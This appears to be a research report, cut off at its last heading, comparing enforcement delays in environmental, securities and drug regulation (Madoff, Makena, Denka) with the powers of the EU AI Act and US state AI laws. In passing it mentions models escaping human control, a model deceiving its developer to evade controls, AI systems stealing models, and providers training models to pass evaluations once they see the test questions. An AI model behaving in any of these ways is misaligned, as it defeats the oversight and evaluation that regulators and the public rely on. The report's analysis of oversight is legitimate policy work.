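# The gap between detecting misconduct and stopping it in regulated industries, and what it means for AI oversight

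## The steps between detecting a violation and ending it

Karanicolas (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement*, defines regulatory enforcement as detecting, investigating and prosecuting breaches of the laws that a public agency administers. In industries such as chemicals, banking and medicines, people often find a harmful practice long before anyone ends it. It can continue for years even when the company's own staff, an auditor or the regulator has the evidence. Governments have only begun to write rules for companies that develop and sell AI systems, so most of the evidence on how such oversight works and fails comes from older industries. Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, drew lessons for AI from the UK's regulation of medicines, finance and carbon emissions, but warned that none of these is a neat match for AI.

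Detection here means the moment when someone who can act, or alert those who can, first has evidence of the harmful conduct. Cessation is when that conduct ends, which may be long before or after a regulator announces a fine. The detection-to-cessation gap is the time between the two and the harm that occurs in that time. The enforcement lag is the part of the gap taken up by investigation, proof, negotiation, hearings and appeals.

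### From the first signal to the final check

A case starts with a signal. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gets its signals mostly from inspections, reports that firms must file, and public tips, according to its *Fact Sheet* on civil enforcement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US securities markets, also watches trading data and the press, as its *How Investigations Work* (2013) describes. The process can stop at this point if an employee says nothing, a firm files a false report, or an agency has nobody free to follow up a tip.

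Someone then has to attribute the harm to a firm. If a chemical is found in a river with five factories on its banks, testing the water may not show where it came from, and the factories usually own the records that would. SEC staff begin with informal inquiries and can compel testimony and documents only once they have a formal order of investigation. Until then, a firm that declines to cooperate can slow the work considerably.

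How much proof the government needs depends on the kind of case. In a US civil case over pollution, it has to show that a violation is more likely than not, and the firm is liable even if it didn't know the rule. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and some level of intent. The EPA's *Basic Information on Enforcement* sets out this distinction. The same evidence may therefore be enough to make a firm install a filter but not to convict anyone. If a judge or jury finds the evidence insufficient, the case ends at this step.

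Proof of a violation does not oblige a regulator to act. SEC investigators take their findings to the commissioners, who decide whether to authorise a case. The EPA needs the Department of Justice to file its lawsuits. Outsiders can rarely force an agency to act, because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused a request from prisoners sentenced to death to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections, a use it had never approved. The Court held that judges should presume they cannot review a refusal to enforce unless Congress has given the agency guidelines to follow, partly because the agency understands the factors to be balanced better than a court does. In 2014 a federal appeals court was similarly deferential in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. FDA*, upholding the FDA's decision not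 to withdraw approval from potentially dangerous animal drugs.

If the agency goes ahead, it needs either an order or the firm's agreement. The EPA tries for agreement first and resolves most cases that way, but a firm that disputes the findings can stretch a case over years. Inside the SEC, an administrative law judge hears the evidence and issues an initial decision. Either side may appeal to the Commission, which can affirm the decision, reverse it or send it back for more hearings. The conduct can continue throughout unless someone has obtained an interim order.

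The firm then has to comply, and it may not. The EPA Office of Inspector General, in *While EPA Regions Enforce at Six Superfund Sites Reviewed* (2019), found that four of the six sites remained in significant noncompliance even though the EPA had taken enforcement action there. (Superfund is the US programme for cleaning up land contaminated with hazardous substances.)

The last step, checking that the conduct has ended, is the easiest to neglect. *EPA Can Reduce Risk of Undetected Clean Air Act Violations* (2015), a report by the EPA Office of Inspector General, examined three court-approved settlements with a cement maker, a coal-fired power company and a sulfuric acid producer, looking at two plants under each. The EPA's files lacked documents that the settlements required. Two plants' operating permits omitted the new requirements, so state permitting and enforcement staff in Louisiana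 and West Virginia did not know about them. The EPA's enforcement office said it had chosen to spend its limited resources on violators not yet under any settlement. That may be sensible, but it leaves unknown when the violations ended. The review included no site visits, and the report concluded only that the EPA lacked reasonable assurance of compliance.

Real cases are less orderly than this sequence. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, divide enforcement into five tasks (detecting, developing a response, applying it, assessing the result and modifying the approach) and stress that each affects the others. For example, a regulator that prosecutes readily may alienate firms and lose the information it needs to detect the next violation. They also note that the common advice to start with persuasion and escalate through warnings and penalties to the loss of a licence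 may not suit potentially catastrophic risks, because there may be no time to escalate gradually. The right response may then be to start with one of the more severe measures.

### Detection by whom, and of what

A detection date should specify who detected the violation, because a company, its auditor, its regulator and the public can each learn of the same harm in a different decade. The makers of PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals used in non-stick pans and firefighting foam, are an extreme case. In *The Devil they Knew*, Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023) concluded from 39 internal documents that companies including DuPont knew of the chemicals' toxicity by 1970, forty years before the public health community. In such a case, the gap between detecting the harm and stopping it is very long if measured from when the company knew, but may be ordinary if measured from when the regulator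 did.

Misconduct that nobody outside the firm has found is a separate problem, and more inspection is the obvious remedy. Borst (2026), extracted in SEJ's *Watchdog*, a news digest for environmental journalists, reported that inspectors visited 5,499 of the 6,827 large US generators of hazardous waste from 2020 to 2024 and found violations at 4,661, or 85% of the sites they visited. The other 1,328 sites, about a fifth of the total, went without inspection. If they broke rules at the same rate, about 1,100 more violators escaped notice, though inspectors may have gone first to the sites they suspected, which would make this estimate too high. For sea fishing, Baldwin and Black cite the judgement of the UK's auditors that the number of undetected infringements was "impossible to determine".

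Where rules are weak, conduct can be harmful, well documented and still lawful, which leaves the regulator with nothing to enforce. When Gaber and colleagues published in June 2023, the US had no enforceable federal limit on any PFAS chemical, only advisory levels and a proposed drinking-water rule. Faster enforcement would not have helped, because the missing step was legislation or rule-making.

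Ending a violation and compensating the people it harmed are separate steps, and a firm can do either without the other. Civil penalties in EPA cases go to the US Treasury, and people exposed to the pollution generally have to seek money through other channels. Davies and Smakman treat redress as a separate function and suggest an ombudsman for people whom AI systems have harmed.

### Approval, penalties and stopping orders

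Medicines differ from the cases so far, in which the product was already on sale or the plant already running when the regulator stepped in. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The firm bears the burden of proof, and the product stays off the market while officials deliberate. Delay therefore costs the firm money and may deprive patients of a useful drug, whereas delay in enforcement after the fact usually benefits the firm. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues for pre-market review partly because enforcement often arrives too late to repair the harm. Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful that the drug model would transfer to the most advanced AI. They argue that a molecule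 is identifiable and has fairly well-known ways of going wrong, while regulators would struggle to define an AI product or list its possible harms in advance.

Once a product is in use, the regulator can impose a financial penalty for a violation, issue a stopping order, or both. The EPA designs its civil penalties to recover what the firm gained by not complying, plus an amount for the seriousness of the violation. A stopping order ends or limits the conduct directly, such as by withholding an approval, banning an import or taking a product off the market. Some stopping orders need much less proof than a penalty. For example, the SEC can suspend trading in a stock when questions arise about the accuracy of a company's disclosures, before anyone has shown that the company lied.

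An injunction is a court order that forbids further unlawful acts or requires specific corrective ones, and anyone who defies it risks further fines or imprisonment. A settlement is an agreement that closes a case in return for payment or promises, often without a trial. In US civil environmental cases, the firm need not admit that it broke the law. A consent decree is the American term for a settlement contained in a court order, as in the three air-pollution cases above.

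A deferred prosecution agreement suspends a criminal prosecution for a set period on condition that the company meets certain terms. In the UK, a judge must first find the agreement fair and in the interests of justice. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes serious fraud and bribery there, had reached thirteen such agreements by May 2026 and publishes them all in *SFO Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (2025). According to its guidance, *Deferred Prosecution Agreements*, prosecutors can charge the company for the original conduct if a court finds that it has breached the terms.

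The date of any of these agreements is a poor guide to when the violation stopped. A firm may have stopped years earlier, when investigators first contacted it, or it may have promised to install equipment that will take three more years to build.

### What earlier detection is worth

Suppose a plant's violation does 2 units of harm a month. Inspectors detect it after 6 months, and the plant stops it after 30. The violation does 2 × 6 = 12 units of harm before detection and 2 × 24 = 48 units after, for a total of 60. The table compares this with three alternatives.

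| Case | Month detected | Month stopped | Harm before detection | Harm after detection | Total | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 6 | 30 | 12 | 48 | 60 | – |
| Detection 3 months earlier, same stop date | 3 | 30 | 6 | 54 | 60 | 0 |
| Detection 3 months earlier, same gap | 3 | 27 | 6 | 48 | 54 | 6 |
| Same detection, half the gap | 6 | 18 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 24 |

If the stop date depends on something other than when the violation is detected, such as a court's calendar or the delivery of new equipment, earlier detection saves nothing and only lengthens the time during which inspectors know about the violation. If the gap stays at 24 months, earlier detection does help, but even instant detection could save no more than 12 units. Cutting a month from the gap saves as much as cutting a month from detection, but the gap has four times as many months to cut.

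These figures also depend on whose detection is counted. If the plant's own engineers noticed the problem in month 1, the gap measured from the company's detection is 29 months and 58 units of harm, almost all the harm done. The constant rate is also a simplification, because a product that is still gaining users does more harm in its last months on sale than in its first. This makes a long gap worse than the table implies.

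Drug withdrawals give some idea of how long real gaps last. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found a median of six years between the first reported adverse reaction and the first withdrawal in any country. The middle half of cases ranged from one year to fifteen. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. Newer drugs had their first reported reactions sooner after launch, but faster reporting was not associated with a shorter wait for withdrawal. This looks like the third row of the table, where detection improved and the gap stayed roughly the same.

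I would not lean on the six-year figure too hard.

The study concerns harm, which need not involve misconduct, and it covers only drugs that were eventually withdrawn. In 71% of cases the best evidence available before withdrawal was a case report or something similar, so "detection" here often means a suspicion. Some of the waiting was probably justified, since withdrawing a drug on weak evidence can deprive patients of an effective treatment. Withdrawal can also happen in some countries and not others. Onakpoya and colleagues counted 179 products withdrawn in only one country and 43 withdrawn worldwide. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, an earlier review of 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths, found that 16 stayed on sale in some countries after at least two others had removed them.

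Regulators also use AI to help detect violations. Karanicolas cites the SEC, which uses machine learning to identify suspicious filings and insider trading, and the EPA, which has experimented with automated targeting of inspections. Without more investigators and lawyers to pursue what these tools find, agencies may end up with a longer queue of known violations.

### Why the gap persists

Enforcement lag explains part of the gap, because investigation, proof and appeals take time even when everyone acts in good faith. A firm can also treat a penalty as a price when it can pay and still profit from the violation. Under regulatory capture, an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, so officials who could act do not. Some firms go jurisdiction shopping, choosing a location, legal form or licence that puts them under a more lenient authority. Officials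 may also hold back a stopping order because it would hurt people who depend on the product or the firm.

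## What the AI laws in force allow regulators to order

The gap between detecting AI misconduct and stopping it depends partly on what regulators may do once they have evidence. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can ask a company to take an AI model off the market and fine the company if it refuses. California and New York have passed laws on the most advanced models, but neither law gives officials that power. Both mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

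The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks. An AI system is a product built on a model, such as the chatbot itself. Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The AI Office, part of the Commission, oversees providers of general-purpose models.

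Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks, such as helping someone build a chemical weapon or escaping human control, its provider must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

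These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Under the Act, a provider must tell the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, but unlike a drug maker, it does not need approval to release the model.

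### Information, evaluation, withdrawal and fines

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents a provider must keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. According to RGPD's *Article 91*, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a formal request. The Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a formal request.

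Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing a request. It can therefore penalise a company for withholding evidence without first proving that its model is harmful, which helps when the suspect owns the records, as in many pollution cases.

If the documents are not enough, or the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92. The European Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), list the kinds of access it can require, including to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the computers that host it. The access can be as broad as that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do, because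 a provider that saw the test questions could train its model to pass the tests.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider in at least the previous 12 months. That could exclude many experts in a small field. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of people qualified to evaluate the most advanced models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

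*Article 93* allows the European Commission to ask a provider for three kinds of measure. The Commission can ask the provider to take steps to comply with its basic duties. It can request measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The only condition for this most severe measure is the general one that it be "necessary and appropriate". A provider that objected to a withdrawal would probably argue in court that the Commission needs at least as much evidence for it as for a milder measure.

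The article uses the word "request" throughout, but Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that does not comply. The provider still has to carry out the withdrawal. The provider of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, could stop offering the model for download but could not delete the copies that other people already have.

The provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue. If the European Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. The Commission can reopen the case under its procedural rules if the provider has broken its commitments or supplied misleading information, or if the risks have changed significantly.

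The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph put 3% at more than €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give it access to the file. Article 101 contains no daily penalty, so the fine does not grow automatically while a provider ignores a withdrawal request.

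### Keeping a model off the market before the case is proved

These steps take time, and the model can stay on sale in the meantime. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the procedural regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026, provides for interim orders against model providers. The AI Act itself does not.

Its Article 5 lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including measures that prevent a model from being made available. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that initial evidence suggests a breach. As with the SEC's trading suspensions, this standard is much lower than the one for a fine.

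Regulators can issue the order only if there is an apparent infringement, so they could not use it against a provider that followed every rule and still produced a dangerous model. This limit may matter little in practice, because the duty to reduce systemic risks is broad and a clearly dangerous model would often be evidence of a breach.

The legal basis is a more serious weakness. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to a fine. Blocking a product from an entire market seems to go beyond setting procedure, and a provider could ask the EU's courts to strike the power down. If the provider won, the Commission could only make requests under Article 93 and fine providers that ignored them.

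### Powers over chatbots and other AI systems

The Commission has stronger powers over some AI systems than over the models beneath them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, granted these powers when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. It made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The AI Office also supervises systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for systems with some sensitive uses, including those provided by law enforcement authorities.

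The AI Office can inspect companies over the AI systems it supervises, which includes entering their premises in the EU, copying records, questioning staff and sealing rooms. It can order corrective measures and have such a system withdrawn or recalled. It can also take provisional measures against a risky system if the company does not correct the problem in time. Fines reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for practices the Act prohibits, and 3% or €15 million for most other breaches.

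The AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company obeys. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, the maximum would be €5 million a day. At that rate, the penalties would equal a fine of 3% of annual turnover after 219 days.

These powers also let the Commission deal with a harmful model by acting against the provider's own chatbot. That would not stop other companies from using the model in their products. Most of those products are supervised by national authorities, which vary in how ready they are.

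The division of work can add delay. A national authority that suspects a breach by a system that the AI Office supervises has to ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will.

### Rules that start later, and authorities that do not yet exist

The AI Act's most detailed requirements for AI systems are not yet in force. They cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices. The AI Omnibus delayed the requirements for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

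Even then, the requirements will not apply to high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could remain exempt for as long as it is sold without a significant design change. Providers of systems intended for public authorities, and the companies or public bodies that use those systems in their work (deployers), have to comply by August 2030.

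The European Parliament and Council said the delay was mainly because technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. Member states should have named those authorities by 2 August 2025. That November, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the amendment, listed their lateness among the problems. At the end of July 2026, the Commission was still reminding member states that enforcement depended on naming authorities and giving them enough resources. In a country without a working authority, there may be nobody who can order a company to stop breaking the rules.

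The Act's bans on certain practices already apply, ahead of the high-risk rules. They cover systems that manipulate people in harmful ways and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general-purpose image generator can fall under the new ban if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguards against it.

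### What the Commission has done with its powers

Of its four powers over AI models, the Commission appears to have used only information requests so far. Reports give different dates for the first batch because they describe different events. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says the AI Office sent the requests on 24 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. The Commission discussed them publicly on 1 September, the date given in *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (The Star, 2026).

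The Commission sent the requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia but did not name them. A spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after its release.

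Mätzler noted that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the AI Omnibus, a company may decline to answer a "simple request" about an AI system, though any answer it gives must be correct. Article 91, which governs requests about models, does not distinguish simple requests from others. The title probably does not make a reply optional, but a provider that wanted to delay could argue that it does.

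The requests come before any formal investigation, and the Commission prefers to start with discussion. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says that the AI Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. Dialogue can be quicker than litigation when a provider cooperates, but it can also let a harmful practice continue during the talks, and outsiders have little way to tell which is happening.

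Under the informal approach before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some of the most advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The Commission can now require that access and fine a provider that refuses.

The number of people available to do this work is also easy to misread. The Next Web's figure of 36 is the staff of the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was taking on 38 additional people. That number probably comes from the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, which estimated that the AI Office's new tasks under the amendment would need 53 full-time posts. The office could fill 15 of these by moving existing staff, leaving 38 to be filled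 by new staff.

Neither figure is the size of the whole AI Office. The 38 posts are mainly for supervising AI systems and running a scheme in which companies can test them, so the unit that evaluates models may gain little from them. Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May 2026 that the AI Office's resources did not match its tasks. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for overseeing general-purpose models by 2030. Under the amended Act, the AI Office must have adequate resources, but the amount is left to the EU's normal budget process.

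### The state laws in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presumed systemic risk. The main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and publish a report when they release a new model. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

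*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains this design as a response to how quickly AI changes. Early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence and gives government bodies a role in checking it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

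A developer has to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers and companies dispute how far such laws cover models still in internal testing. Ziosi argues that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

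Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For the smallest company subject to the main duties, that is 0.2% of annual revenue, although several violations could add up to more. The law does not let anyone order a developer to withhold or withdraw a model. If a developer releases a model in circumstances where its own framework rules out release, the attorney general can seek a penalty afterwards. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

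New York's law changed in a similar way. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The amended act is much closer to SB 53, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

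Illinois has also enacted a law focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute. All three state laws are exposed to federal attempts to override them.

Proposals in Congress deal more directly with stopping a model. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to The Next Web, the bill would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down or shut off any model that cost at least $100 million to train. This would make an order to stop a model easier to carry out, but someone would still need the legal authority to issue one.

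The table compares the powers in the EU, California and New York.

| Law | Who detects | Who may order a stop | Interim order | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Providers, the AI Office, the Scientific Panel, whistleblowers and companies that build on the model | The Commission, by a request backed by fines | Yes, if urgent and there is prima facie evidence of a breach; untested | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
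| AI Act: systems under the AI Office | Providers, the AI Office, national authorities, users and whistleblowers | The AI Office | Yes | 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches; daily penalties are extra |
| AI Act: other systems | Providers, deployers and national authorities | National authorities, where they exist | Yes | The same fines, without the AI Office's daily penalties |
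| California: SB 53 | Developers and whistleblowers | Nobody under this law | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers | Nobody under this law | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

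## Delay between evidence and action

Powers like those in the AI Act shorten the time between detecting misconduct and stopping it only if officials use them soon after the evidence arrives. Proving a case, negotiating, holding hearings and hearing appeals all add to the delay, as does failing to understand the first signal. A change of government can also end a case before anyone has ruled on it. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with the others.

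### Sixteen years of complaints about Madoff

Bernard Madoff, a New York stockbroker and money manager, ran a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from later ones. The SEC received the first complaint connected with it in June 1992, sixteen and a half years before Madoff confessed in December 2008. The ABA Journal put the fraud at $65 billion.

In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), the SEC's inspector general told the US Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff, and that two articles in 2001 had questioned his unusually steady returns. One complainant wrote in 2000, 2001 and 2005, and the last version listed about 30 warning signs. Another complaint consisted of emails that SEC examiners found in 2004 at a different firm. Its staff had worked out that Madoff couldn't be trading the options he reported, because the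 exchanges didn't handle enough volume and nobody could plausibly have been taking the other side of the trades elsewhere.

The SEC responded with two investigations and three examinations, but its staff mostly looked at other questions. In 1992 staff suspected that an associate of Madoff's was running a Ponzi scheme and made sure that the associate's customers got their money back. They seem not to have considered that Madoff might have taken that money from other clients. In 2004 and 2005 two teams looked mainly for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders). The teams worked in different offices, and one learned of the other's work from Madoff himself. In the investigation that followed the 2005 complaint, staff spent most of their effort on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had received adequate disclosures.

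Asking an independent third party whether Madoff's trades had taken place would have exposed him. The obvious party to ask was the Depository Trust Company (DTC), a clearing agency with its own records of share holdings. Examiners looked at DTC records in 1992, but they got them from Madoff. In 2006, according to the ABA Journal, he gave the SEC his DTC account number and assumed that one phone call would expose him the following Monday, but nobody made the call.

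SEC staff came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several other times. One team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers for trading data, but didn't send it because the data would take too long to review. A financial institution that Madoff claimed to use to clear trades told an SEC official that his account showed no activity for the period in question. The official saw no need to follow up, and the examiners working on the case testified that they never saw the reply.

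Consultants who reviewed the examinations for the SEC (2009) concluded that examiners had not understood how Madoff supposedly executed, cleared and settled trades. An examiner without that knowledge could mistake a reply showing no activity for a clerical matter. Kotz found no evidence that financial ties, a personal relationship or pressure from senior officials had influenced the work, so regulatory capture is a poor explanation here.

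Kotz was writing with hindsight, and regulators receive many complaints that lead nowhere. But the check was easy to make, and several private firms with no power to demand documents had decided not to invest because of the same warning signs. Kotz considered recommending that examiners verify a sample of trades with a third party whenever they receive a specific allegation of fraud.

The failed examinations also did harm because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had looked at his business, which reassured some of them. A shallow evaluation of an AI model could give customers the same false reassurance if the developer cites it to them.

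### Proof and a hearing: Makena

FDA officials understood the evidence on the drug Makena and still needed years to act on it. The FDA approved Makena on 3 February 2011 to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already had one. It used accelerated approval, which lets patients have a drug for a serious condition before anyone has confirmed its benefit. The agency based its approval on a trial of 463 women, in which 37% of those on Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The trial did not show that fewer babies died or fell ill, so the FDA required a second trial to find out.

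That trial enrolled 1,708 women between 2009 and 2018. Serious complications or death affected 5.4% of newborns in the Makena group and 5.2% in the placebo group, according to the FDA's *Presentation by the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*. Makena didn't delay births either. On 29 October 2019, when Makena had been on the market for more than eight years, the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 0 that the trial had failed to verify a benefit.

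Removing it took another 41 months.

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers' vote to the FDA's proposal to withdraw approval | 29 October 2019 – 5 October 2020 | 11 months |
| Proposal to the decision to grant a hearing | 5 October 2020 – 18 August 2021 | 10 months |
| Decision to the hearing itself | 18 August 2021 – 17 October 2022 | 14 months |
| Hearing to withdrawal | 17 October 2022 – 6 April 2023 | 6 months |

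The first stage was partly a matter of judgement, since the advisers had split on whether Makena should stay on the market, as the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval* reported. The longest stage was spent on preparation. *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) described a year of disputes over documents, work on the questions for the committee and consultation over its membership. The hearing lasted three days.

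The burden of proof was on Makena's manufacturer throughout. The FDA could withdraw approval if the required trial failed to verify a benefit, without having to prove that the drug was dangerous or useless. Covis, which bought Makena's owner, AMAG, soon after the FDA proposed withdrawal, agreed at the hearing that the trial had not verified a benefit. But Makena stayed on the market until the FDA had completed every step, so Covis could keep selling it even after losing the main argument. The same uncertainty would have kept the drug off the market if it had not yet been approved.

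Covis argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them in Russia and Ukraine, and that Makena might still help those at higher risk. FDA scientists tested this and found no group of women in the trial who benefited. They estimated that another trial would take more than ten years. The committee voted 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that Makena was effective.

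Covis offered to withdraw Makena voluntarily "at some point in the future", according to Pink Sheet's *Makena*, but FDA officials preferred a formal order because it gave more certainty and would remove the generic versions at the same time. Makers of other drugs had always given in once the FDA made clear that it intended to order a withdrawal, and Fortune (2023) reported that this was the first time the agency had forced out a drug with accelerated approval. The lack of precedent may partly explain the extra care over procedure.

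Congress changed the withdrawal procedure in December 2022. The FDA must still give the manufacturer notice and reasons, but a meeting and a written appeal replace a hearing like Makena's. The drug still stays on the market during this shorter procedure. The FDA can also require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, though this would have made little difference to Makena, whose trial began in 2009 and still took nine years. The new withdrawal procedure did not apply to Makena because Congress exempted cases already in progress. Pink Sheet's *FDA One Step Closer To Makena Withdrawal* reports that the FDA later used the procedure for Pepaxto, a cancer drug, and that a senior official from another part of the agency decided the appeal.

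### A change of government: Denka

Denka Performance Elastomer makes neoprene, a synthetic rubber, at a plant in LaPlace, Louisiana, that it bought from DuPont. Neoprene production releases chloroprene into the air. In 2010 the EPA published an assessment concluding that chloroprene was likely to cause cancer in humans.

In February 2023 the Justice Department sued Denka on the EPA's behalf, after both the EPA and Denka had monitored the air near the plant for several years. Long-term concentrations were up to 14 times the level recommended for a lifetime of exposure, and more than 300 young children attended a school about 450 feet from the plant. Both therefore had evidence well before the suit, although the 2010 assessment covered the chemical in general, not this plant.

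The government sued under section 303 of the Clean Air Act, which covers an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have applied until the case was decided, but did not get one in 2023. Denka's law firm, Bracewell (2025), says it also persuaded the court to let Denka gather evidence from the government despite the EPA's objections. The EPA postponed a trial due in March 2024 to finish a new rule covering the plant's emissions. Denka then obtained extra time from Louisiana in response to that rule.

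The Justice Department, under a new president, announced on 7 March 2025 that it was dropping the suit, according to the European Rubber Journal's *US drops case against Denka chloroprene rubber plant* (2025). It said the dismissal carried out President Trump's executive order against diversity programmes. Chemistry World's *US drops chloroprene emissions lawsuit against Denka* reported that the government also argued the suit had stretched legal definitions. That may be a reasonable legal objection, but no court ruled on it or on whether the emissions were endangering anyone.

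Denka said it had spent $35 million on upgrades and that its emissions were at a historic low, according to Living on Earth's *Feds Drop Major Polluter Case*. If that is true, some of the harm ended without a court judgment, perhaps because of pressure from regulators. But emissions could still be above the recommended level.

The EPA sued with less than two years left in the presidential term. A contested case can easily take longer than that, so a slow start also increases the chance that a new administration will drop the case. A preliminary injunction would have reduced exposure in the meantime, though the new administration could have asked the court to lift it.

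### When waiting costs more than a mistaken stop

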